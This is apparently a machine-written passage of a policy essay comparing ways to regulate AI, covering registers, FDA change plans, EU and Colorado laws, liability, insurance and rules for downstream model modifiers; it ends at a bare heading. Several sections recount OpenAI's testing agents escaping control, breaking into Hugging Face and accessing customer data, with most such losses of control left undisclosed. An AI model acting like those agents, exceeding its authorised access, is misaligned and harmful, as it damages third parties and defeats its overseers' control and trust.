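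China's register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations in November 2025. About 76 per cent of the organisations had registered just one, and the top five filers accounted for only 105 entries. A regulator who checked only the top filers would therefore miss nearly all the registered algorithms, whereas a tax on natural gas can reach most of the production through a few hundred operators. One official spending a week on each entry would need more than 100 years to go through the register once.

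Companies must also report changes within ten working days. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions, and did not try to measure whether the register reduces harm. The public sees only basic facts, such as the company's name and the algorithm's purpose, so outsiders can't check much either. The system also helps the state control what people read. For instance, large-model providers must submit lists of blocked keywords, a requirement most democracies would not want to copy.

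China's separate filings for large models and for the services built on them could be a useful approach elsewhere. When an app uses a model that has already been filed, a local office can handle the app's registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Officials therefore don't have to examine the same model from scratch for each new app. By the end of February 2026, 796 generative services had completed the full filing and 481 applications had completed the registration.

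### Planned changes to medical devices

Registering a system once is not enough if it changes every month. American medical device manufacturers used to need a new FDA submission for each significant change, which is awkward for AI because developers often need to retrain it. The FDA now lets manufacturers include a "predetermined change control plan" in their original application, and its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

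A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours on scans and expects to retrain it for new scanners. Its plan could specify which scans it will use for testing and how accurate the new version must be. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another submission. It would need a new submission to release a version that detects a different disease.

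Preparing a plan takes more work at the start, before anyone knows which changes will be worth making. If a plan costs $300,000 to prepare and each later submission would cost $120,000 (both figures are invented), the plan saves money once it covers three changes. A company that planned for five changes but needed only two would lose $60,000. The FDA also gives up reviewing each test result before the new version reaches patients, because it approves the method of testing instead.

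Change plans suit a manufacturer that controls its own model. A company that builds its device on another developer's general-purpose model may not know what the next update will do, so it can't describe the change in advance. It could keep using an old version, but only as long as the developer supports it.

### Postponement in Europe and repeal in Colorado

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. The duties for stand-alone systems for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned (the law firm Cobalt lists the old and new dates for both). The amendments that delayed these duties came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital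 AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The delay was partly because companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. That is a reasonable excuse, because "test the system for bias" means little until someone decides which test to use. But the delay also shows how much preparation this approach takes when one law covers uses as different as exam marking and border control.

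The EU also lets providers argue that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. This exemption resembles New York's loophole, but it isn't available for systems that profile people, so most software that ranks job applicants should stay covered. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments give companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which may also help with missing data.

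Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect. The act would have required organisations using high-risk systems to manage their risks and carry out impact assessments. The legislature had already postponed its start from February to June 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to worries about overregulation, federal pressure on state AI laws and the European delay. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, as saying of the original law, "It was pretty aggressive."

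The replacement drops the impact assessments and focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. It covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, a phrase quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Unless the state interprets that phrase strictly, employers in Colorado could make the same convenient judgements as those in New York.

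### Small firms and general-purpose models

As with Sweden's carbon schemes, much of the cost of checking is the same for firms of any size, so small firms pay more per customer. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made a related complaint about a new set of AI bills in New York City. In its testimony (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*), it warned that broad definitions could cover routine office software, and asked for duties on clearly defined high-risk uses instead. Even this opponent of the bills prefers rules on particular uses to rules on whole categories of technology, though firms can escape a narrow definition more easily.

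A blanket exemption for small firms would cover many vendors whose software screens applicants for large employers. It would be better to base the duties on how many people a system affects and how badly. Local Law 144 puts the audit on the employer partly because the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere, so many employers have to arrange audits of software they didn't build, often without access to its workings or training data.

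General-purpose models are harder to regulate. A recruiter can paste 50 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best five. The developer did not build the chatbot as a hiring tool, and the employer may not know the recruiter has used it as one. Registering every use is unworkable because one AI agent can do thousands of tasks. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits and laws focus on listed high-stakes uses, and instead looks for bias across everyday activities. Duties on the model's developer can fill some of this gap, and a ban on using unaudited tools to choose employees would at least give the employer a reason to control which tools its recruiters use.

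The best argument for regulating individual systems is that existing regulators often understand the setting where a system is used. The FDA knew how to judge evidence about medical devices before any of them contained AI, and it could keep a product off the market. New York's consumer department had less relevant expertise and didn't ask for help.

### When a licence is worth its cost

A licence requires a firm to get permission before it uses or sells a system. It is worth requiring if the harm it prevents in a year exceeds the cost of checking and delay:

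$$N \times b \times h \times e \; > \; c \times (1+u) + d$$

Here *N* is the number of people the system affects in a year, *b* is the share of them it would harm without a licence, *h* is the average harm to each person harmed, and *e* is the share of that harm the licence prevents. The cost of one check is *c*, the number of updates a year that need another check is *u*, and the value lost through delay is *d*.

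Suppose an algorithm reads scans for 200,000 patients a year and harms one in 1,000 of them, at an average cost of $5,000 per harmed patient. A licence that prevents half of this harm saves $500,000 a year. If the licence requires one check plus another for each update, at $100,000 per check, and delays cost $50,000, then with two updates a year it costs $350,000 and is worth having. With ten updates a year, it would cost $1.15 million, more than it saves, unless a change plan removed the need for most of the extra checks.

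Suppose a small company uses a hiring tool to screen 300 applicants a year. The tool wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them, and each person wrongly rejected loses $2,000 on average. A licence that prevented half of this harm would save $15,000 a year, too little to justify a $100,000 licence for that employer. But if 1,000 similar employers use the same tool, a single licence for the vendor could prevent $15 million of harm a year. Employers would still need to keep records of whom the tool rejected, because the vendor's licence would not show how each employer sets its cut-off score.

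## Rules on outcomes

A rule on outcomes prohibits a result and leaves people free to decide how to avoid it. For example, American employers may not turn applicants away for being over 40, whether a manager, a checklist or an AI system makes the choice. A court hearing a discrimination claim looks at what happened to the applicants, whereas a licensing office would have to study the hiring tool before it was used.

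Outcome rules take three main forms. Liability makes whoever is responsible for a harm pay for it afterwards. A ban on a particular use of AI can apply even if nobody has suffered a loss. The EU's AI Act bans uses in its top tier of risk, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) calls "unacceptable". A duty to remove or report begins once something has gone wrong, as when a platform must take down an image or a developer must tell the state about a serious incident.

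### The case for regulating results

A rule on outcomes, like a charge on emissions, rewards every way of preventing the harm. Suppose criminals use cloned voices to trick banks into transferring money, and the law makes the banks refund their customers. A bank can train its staff, delay large transfers, call customers back on a known number or buy software that detects cloned voices. It has a reason to use whichever stops the most fraud for the money, and to look for something better. A law requiring developers to watermark synthetic speech would reward only that precaution.

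Outcome rules also avoid arguments about what counts as AI. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers forged images made with AI "or any other computer-generated or technological means", so someone who uses an ordinary photo editor commits the same offence. Outcome rules can also last for decades, while a compute threshold may need changing within a few years. The American law on age discrimination dates from 1967, and the EU's previous directive on defective products dates from 1985. The EU eventually rewrote that directive, partly to make clear that software is a product.

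Some people would go further and regulate only the use of AI, not its development. They can point to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model's safety depends on what people do with it. Rules on development burden harmless projects as well as dangerous ones, and courts already know how to deal with fraud and discrimination. The White House is close to this position. It wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley put the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

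Other supporters want liability on top of existing rules. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want a new law, and one of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants it to cover testing and development, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Centre-right members reply that the AI Act is enough.

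The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for proposals to regulate only use, because OpenAI was testing the model and there was no customer to punish. A law on outcomes can still apply to the developer. That makes regulating outcomes a stronger position than regulating use, although people often treat the two as the same.

An outcome rule can still be too broad. If legislators define the outcome carelessly, the rule may also forbid a good deal of lawful speech. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that federal courts blocked laws in Hawaii and California against deceptive AI-generated election material because the laws could discourage parody and satire.

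### What has to be proved, and against whom

For an outcome rule to work, someone must be able to see the harm, trace it to a party and make that party pay. Four current examples vary a lot on all three.

| Law or case | Who answers | What has to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, criminal offence | Person who publishes a forged image of an adult | Knowing publication without consent, and either harm or intent to harm |
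| Take It Down Act, removal duty | Platform | A valid request and a failure to remove the image within 48 hours |
| *Mobley v. Workday*, age claim | Vendor of hiring software | The software put older applicants at a disadvantage |
| EU product liability directive | Manufacturer, and sometimes its importer or distributor | A defect, damage and a causal link between them |
| California's suit against OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, or a public nuisance |

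### Forged images

Under the Take It Down Act, a forgery must look real to a reasonable person, so the definition excludes crude fakes, however humiliating. Prosecutors must also show that the victim had not voluntarily exposed in public the content the image depicts, and that the content is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child.

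The act does not make it an offence to sell the app that made the picture, or to make an image without publishing it or threatening to publish it. Minnesota tried to fill this gap by banning nudification technology itself, and the AI company xAI sued to block the law. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks society should shun such apps but considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

The harm is visible once the victim finds the image, which could take months. The victim must then send the platform a signed request that identifies the image, and wait up to 48 hours. If the platform does not remove the image, the victim can report it to the Federal Trade Commission, as the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. The agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America.

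Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, but a cropped or recoloured version may need a new request. The act does not cover email. A platform can be penalised for leaving up an unlawful image, but the act protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith, so free-speech advocates have some reason to worry that platforms will remove lawful images.

Tracing the publisher is easier when one company holds all the records. According to Techdirt, police have arrested several people for using xAI's Grok to make child abuse imagery, in some cases after reports from xAI's sister platform X. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no such record. Even when the facts are known, the parties can disagree about who should pay. Victims are suing xAI over images Grok produced, and xAI has sued one of its users.

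The text of the act gives victims no right to sue, although Curl and Rozenshtein say that it does. A court must order a convicted offender to pay restitution, so compensation depends on a conviction and the offender's ability to pay.

### Hiring software

American discrimination laws mostly apply to employers, and the software company Workday did not employ the people its tools screened. The plaintiff, Mobley, argued that Workday was the employers' "agent". According to the law firm Akin Gump, the court found this plausible because customers seemed to have handed over their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The ruling relied heavily on how much the software decided by itself, so a vendor whose product only offers advice might escape liability.

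The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025 the court preliminarily approved a collective action, which lets many applicants join one case, according to the law firm Maynard Nexsen. The group may include millions of people, according to the blog Law and the Workplace. The applicants allege "disparate impact", meaning that a practice harms one group more than others, regardless of intent. Workday argued that the federal age law does not let job applicants bring such a claim, and HR Dive reports that the company cited decisions by two appeals courts. The judge let the claim proceed and in July 2026 refused to allow an early appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

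A collective action can help reveal a pattern that one rejected applicant can't see. But in June 2026 the judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protected it. The best evidence of a harm already hard to see may therefore stay secret, and other vendors now have a reason to commission their tests through lawyers. The case is also slow. It began in 2023, and the tools have presumably changed since then.

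### Defective products in Europe

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. The victim does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

Proving a defect in an AI system could still be very hard, so the directive eases the burden of proof for claimants. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Claimants will have fewer safety rules to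 rely on at first, because the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

The directive also makes it easier to find someone to sue. A company counts as the manufacturer if it sells a product under its own name, or if it substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market. The second group could include many downstream developers. If a defective model inside the product caused the damage, the model's developer can be liable too, and the victim can claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

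These rules are generous but cover a narrow set of harms. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use solely for work, or the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work. If an AI agent that runs a house turns off the heating in January and the owner falls ill, the owner can claim. The owner cannot claim under the directive if the same agent loses €5,000 of their savings on a bad investment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent. A job applicant who suffers discrimination would also need a different law.

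The directive would not have helped Hugging Face either, because Hugging Face is a company. OpenAI might have had a second defence, since a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, says that several members of the European Parliament see a gap here.

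A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a lot for AI, since new models sometimes behave in ways that nobody predicted. It would be weaker for a hosted model, because the manufacturer has to keep up with scientific knowledge for as long as it controls the product.

### California's suit against OpenAI

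California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, in violation of the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims public nuisance, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes as interference with rights shared by a community or many people. The state argues that OpenAI's methods put the public and critical infrastructure at risk, so it is asking the court to treat the danger itself as a harm.

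California wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Such orders would help with a weakness of ordinary damages, which cover only actual losses. The agents that broke into Hugging Face accessed five customer datasets but apparently did little lasting damage, so compensation would be small compared with the harm the same agents might have done to a hospital.

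The state is also asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for every user the company had misled, and there were a million such users, the total would be $5 billion. A penalty this unpredictable is a poor guide to how much a company should spend on safety.

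Much of the argument will probably be about whether the attack was foreseeable. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls it "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and had ignored or missed earlier signs of escape. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. That reply may not help the company much, because a problem is easier to foresee when every major laboratory already knows about it.

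A separate suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relies on California's computer-access law and seeks a court order against further intrusions rather than money. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Such laws usually punish people who knowingly break in, and it is unclear whose knowledge counts when a company's AI agents act without instructions. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

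Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so courts would not need to ask what it could have foreseen. American courts already apply this rule to "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting, which stay dangerous even when people take care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, would put advanced AI in this category. But Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work and could hold back open-source development. It could also push AI companies into their customers' lines of business, presumably because a developer liable for its customers' mistakes would rather run the service itself.

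Strict liability does not help people trace harm to its source. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the break-in, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The complaint says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It also says, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its 80 or more losses of control. Many of the others may have harmed nobody, but outsiders had no way to check. Lawsuits could make this worse, because a company that expects its disclosures to appear in a complaint has a reason to disclose less. A legal duty to report incidents would limit its freedom to withhold them.

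### When a firm cannot pay

Suppose a firm's carelessness could cause a harm of *H* dollars, the firm can pay at most *A*, and *q* is the chance that someone traces the harm to it. If damages equal the harm, liability gives the firm this share of the incentive it needs:

$$\text{share of the needed incentive} = q \times \frac{\min(H, A)}{H}$$

| Harm | Most the firm can pay | Chance of tracing | Share of the needed incentive |
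|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 billion | 100% | All |
| $100 million | $1 billion | 50% | A half |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | 100% | A tenth |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | 50% | A twentieth |

Suppose the $10 billion harm has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, and a safeguard costing $50 million a year would cut that to 1 per cent. The safeguard would prevent an average of $100 million of harm a year, twice its cost. But a firm that cared only about money would not buy it, because the firm can lose only $1 billion. The safeguard would save the firm an average of $10 million a year if such harms were always traced, or $5 million if only half were.

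Real firms also care about their reputations, and their managers may care about the victims. The largest AI developers can pay a great deal, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement shows. Liability can therefore work well for ordinary accidents caused by large companies. It is weakest for small firms whose products can do enormous damage, and for harms too large for any company to cover.

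### Higher damages and insurance

Courts can make up for untraced harms by raising the damages for traced ones. Suppose a firm has $1 billion, and victims trace only half of the $100 million harms it causes. If a court doubles the damages to $200 million for each traced harm, the firm pays an average of $100 million per harm. Doubling the damages for a $10 billion harm would not make the firm pay more, because it would already owe more than it has.

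A court could instead charge the firm for the larger risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose the same carelessness that creates the 2 per cent chance of disaster also causes a $20 million accident once every five years on average. The firm's assets would fall $9 billion short of the cost of a disaster, an expected shortfall of $180 million a year. Adding $900 million to the damages for each small accident would recover that amount on average, and the firm could just afford the $920 million total. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and the method fails if the disaster comes first.

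Compulsory insurance looks more promising. If the firm had to insure against the full $10 billion and tracing was certain, a fair premium would be about $200 million a year. The safeguard would cut the premium to $100 million, so the firm would have reason to spend $50 million on it. If the insurer could tell a good safeguard from a bad one, it would also have a reason to inspect the firm.

That is much harder for catastrophic harm. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and there are few records of AI disasters. They also rely on customers not all claiming at once, but one flaw in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day. An insurer would therefore cap its payout. If it covered only $2 billion of the $10 billion, the safeguard would cut the premium by just $20 million a year, and the firm would again decline to buy the safeguard.

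The European directive lets governments compensate victims when the liable firm is insolvent, preferably without using public money. This gives firms no extra reason to be careful unless the compensation comes from a fund that charges riskier firms more. No fund or insurer could pay for a disaster that killed a large part of the population.

The directive leaves nuclear accidents to international conventions where they apply. These generally make a plant's operator liable regardless of fault and require it to hold insurance, but let countries cap the operator's liability. As well as imposing liability, countries that run reactors have regulators license and inspect a plant before it starts up.

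## Choosing and combining points, with three worked cases

A nuclear plant faces one rule before it starts up and another after an accident, because neither is enough alone. Most AI harms probably need at least two rules as well, partly because the parties in the supply chain know different things. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best how they will use a system but may not have heard of flaws found further up the chain, and concludes that nobody sees the whole chain. Another reason is that when several parties could each reduce a harm, any party that a liability rule leaves out has too little reason to try. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point, drawing on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law.

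Two imperfect safeguards can also block more harmful requests than either would alone. If a developer's filter blocks 80 per cent of harmful requests and the deployer's check blocks half of the rest, 10 per cent get through. But the two may fail on the same requests. If the deployer's check catches only requests that the filter already blocks, it adds nothing and 20 per cent still get through.

A badly placed second rule can even make the first party less careful.

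### When a downstream rule backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for one field. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The firms then agree how to split the revenue. The developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

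In the simplest version, the firms' profits are

$$U_G = \delta r s_1 - c_0 s_0^2 \qquad\qquad U_D = (1-\delta)\, r s_1 - c_1 (s_1 - s_0)^2$$

*U*<sub>G</sub> is the developer's profit and *U*<sub>D</sub> the specialist's. The model's safety is *s*₀ when the developer hands it over and *s*₁ when the product is finished. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue *r*, and the developer gets a share *δ* of it. Each firm's cost is its coefficient, *c*₀ or *c*₁, times the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

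Let *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1, and let the firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49. The developer knows the specialist will make up any shortfall, because the specialist still earns a tiny profit by doing so. The developer therefore adds nothing, which saves its entire cost and loses it only half of the revenue from the missing 0.01.

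| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a minimum that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A minimum of 0.38 would cut the product's safety by almost a quarter. Lower minimums change nothing, and a minimum of 0.5 or more can't make the product less safe because the finished product has to meet it. If the firms instead choose the split that gives them the largest joint profit, the 0.49 rule still lowers safety to 0.49, and the specialist's profit falls to zero.

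Laufer and colleagues proved that in this simple version, some weak minimum will backfire whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. They also solved 49,686 games in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety, and found backfiring under all three bargaining methods they tried.

A strong rule on the specialist alone reaches a safety level of 1 in the table, but the specialist earns nothing, so any extra cost would drive it out of the market. Minimums for both firms reach the same level and leave both better off than no rule. Without the rule, a promise to meet these minimums wouldn't be credible, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less once the developer had paid for its part.

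In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a downstream rule to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. Laufer also says the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

The result depends on customers paying for safety. If neither firm would have invested in safety without a rule, there is no voluntary effort to lose, so a weak rule can't make things worse. This is probably more true of fake nudes, where the victim is a stranger to both firms, than of medical software, where hospitals will pay more for a reliable product. Contracts can also help. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which the developer isn't liable for accidents but downstream firms can pay it for extra safety training. A legislator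 planning a modest downstream rule should still find out what upstream developers already do voluntarily, and consider making it compulsory.

### Firms that modify a model

In practice, far more than two firms are involved. When Williams, Schuett and Anderljung wrote *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of other models. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023.

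Cheap modifications can make a model much more capable or less safe. Davidson and colleagues, cited by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, studied ways to improve a model after its original training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than using five times the training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so a downstream developer may not know that it has made a model more dangerous.

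A government could regulate these firms directly by making them register, test their modified models and report incidents. Officials could then act against a firm that removed a safeguard. But they would have thousands of firms to supervise, and small firms might leave the market or ignore the rule.

The law could instead make the original developer deal with the risk. The developer would test how others might modify its model, vet customers, watch what they fine-tune it on, and leave a margin of safety. Much of this is impractical for open-weight models. This approach might also lead developers to forbid useful modifications or to store customers' conversations for long periods. And if the law banned only the original developer from training on certain data, the developer could set up a subsidiary to do it.

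The lightest option is to rely on voluntary guidance and existing negligence law. This needs little or no new legislation, but many small firms would not follow the guidance, and victims would struggle to prove which firm had been careless.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung recommend issuing guidance now and including downstream risks in any law on upstream developers. They would add duties for downstream developers only if serious harm continued. Those duties would apply to a firm only if the original model was regulated and the firm either had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had other reasons to think the risk might be unacceptable. The firm would have to register and show that its version was safe enough.

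This order makes sense for harms that a government can observe and correct. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where waiting for harm could be disastrous. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung also found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. A duty on anyone who knowingly removes the safeguards from a regulated model could reasonably start at once, since it would affect few honest firms.

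The EU already treats a firm that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models (Freshfields). The new provider's duties cover only the modification. The test applies only to downstream firms, because the EU treats further training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle (Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025)).

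For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a third of the training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $17 million at the rental price assumed there. The researchers who put dangerous biology back into filtered models used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training used. The EU test will therefore miss almost every firm or person who cheaply makes an existing model dangerous, although it finds firms that have nearly built a new one.

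Hacker and Holweg would instead judge a change by its kind. Sun and colleagues report that this proposal treats written instructions to a model and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and reinforcement learning and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) as substantial. This tracks risk better, though regulators would have to decide what "minor" means. The EU does something similar for high-risk systems such as hiring software. A third party that substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider, and retraining counts as substantial only if it was not planned for in the original assessment (*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026)).

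### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Regulating large developers as companies needs its own trigger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest, as an example, $1 billion of spending on advanced AI research and development, in the last calendar year or planned for the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

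Their case rests partly on how hard it is to count compute. States could differ on whether to count repeated work twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. They could also differ on whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or to run a model that keeps learning after release. A model might therefore be covered in one state and not in another. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would have a worse problem, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

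A firm can also create risks that no rule on a single model would cover. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security, or let a rival country steal a powerful training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a very capable agent that knows nothing about making biological threats and a weaker model that does. Each might be fairly safe alone, but not if the two work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where a failure inside the company can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast it with medicines, which rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

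The obvious objection is that a firm can build a dangerous model without spending $1 billion. By the earlier estimate, renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $140 million, so a firm that spent almost nothing on staff could do seven such runs and stay below the trigger. As a possible answer, Ball and Ramakrishnan mention letting a model-based trigger impose duties on the whole firm.

Developers can also manipulate how they report spending. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that they could hide much of their work if the rules let them leave out abandoned experiments and repeated computation. A firm could also split itself into several companies, each below the limit. The law would need to combine the spending of companies under common control, but this would still miss formally independent firms that worked closely together.

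A trigger determines who is covered, but not what they must do. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no existing law requires a developer's practices to be adequate. Lawfare reports that one idea under consideration in the US executive branch is a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers and whose decisions a government supervisor could review. Critics fear that the industry would capture it. Experience with the auditors in Gujarat suggests that this is a serious worry unless the organisation's inspectors have secure funding and someone independent repeats some of their checks.

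Rules on large developers would also do nothing about a small company that sells a biased hiring tool or a nudification app.

### What an AI tax would count

A tax on AI would also need a point of attachment, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, by Faivre and Cen, compares several. A tax on tokens or on paid access to models would fall on use but miss most training, and it would encourage large customers to build their own models. A tax on purchases of data-centre computing time would reach training too, but a developer could avoid it by owning the data centre. A tax on data centres' electricity and water would cover both developers who rent computing time and those who own data centres, but it would also fall on computing unrelated to AI unless someone could separate the two.

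A tax on unusually high profits could raise money for oversight or for people who lose their jobs, but a developer would pay the same whether it earned those profits safely or carelessly. Faivre and Cen doubt that governments should tax some harms. A tax on discrimination, for instance, would suggest that a firm may discriminate as long as it pays.

### Three cases compared

The table takes three harms through the same steps. The first count comes from Epoch AI, and the others are assumptions.

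| Step | Help with biological weapons | Bias in hiring | Forged intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Deaths from a weapon made with AI's help | An applicant loses a job on unlawful grounds | Someone publishes a fake without consent |
| Stage that settles it | Making and releasing the weapon | The employer's use of the tool | Publication |
| Proxy | Training compute, then tests of biological ability | Selection rates at the employer's real cut-off | For apps, the images they will generate; none needed for platforms |
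| Parties to supervise | 12 developers with models above 10²⁵ FLOP in June 2025; 50 developers of biological models (assumed) | 200 vendors and 20,000 employers (assumed) | 300 apps and 2,000 platforms (assumed) |
| Main evasion | Retraining, small models, foreign open weights | Claiming that a person makes the decision | Models run at home; apps that reopen under new names |
| Independent measurement | Outside tests, including of small models | Matched test applications | Surveys of victims and test reports to platforms |
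| Main duty | Developer, before release | Audit by the vendor, records kept by the employer | Removal by platforms, ban on apps |
| Backstop | Screening of DNA orders | Discrimination claims | Prosecution of the publisher |
| Fact that would change the answer | Open models that anyone can download give the same help | Employers' cut-offs cause most of the bias | Most fakes come from models run at home |

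### Help with biological weapons

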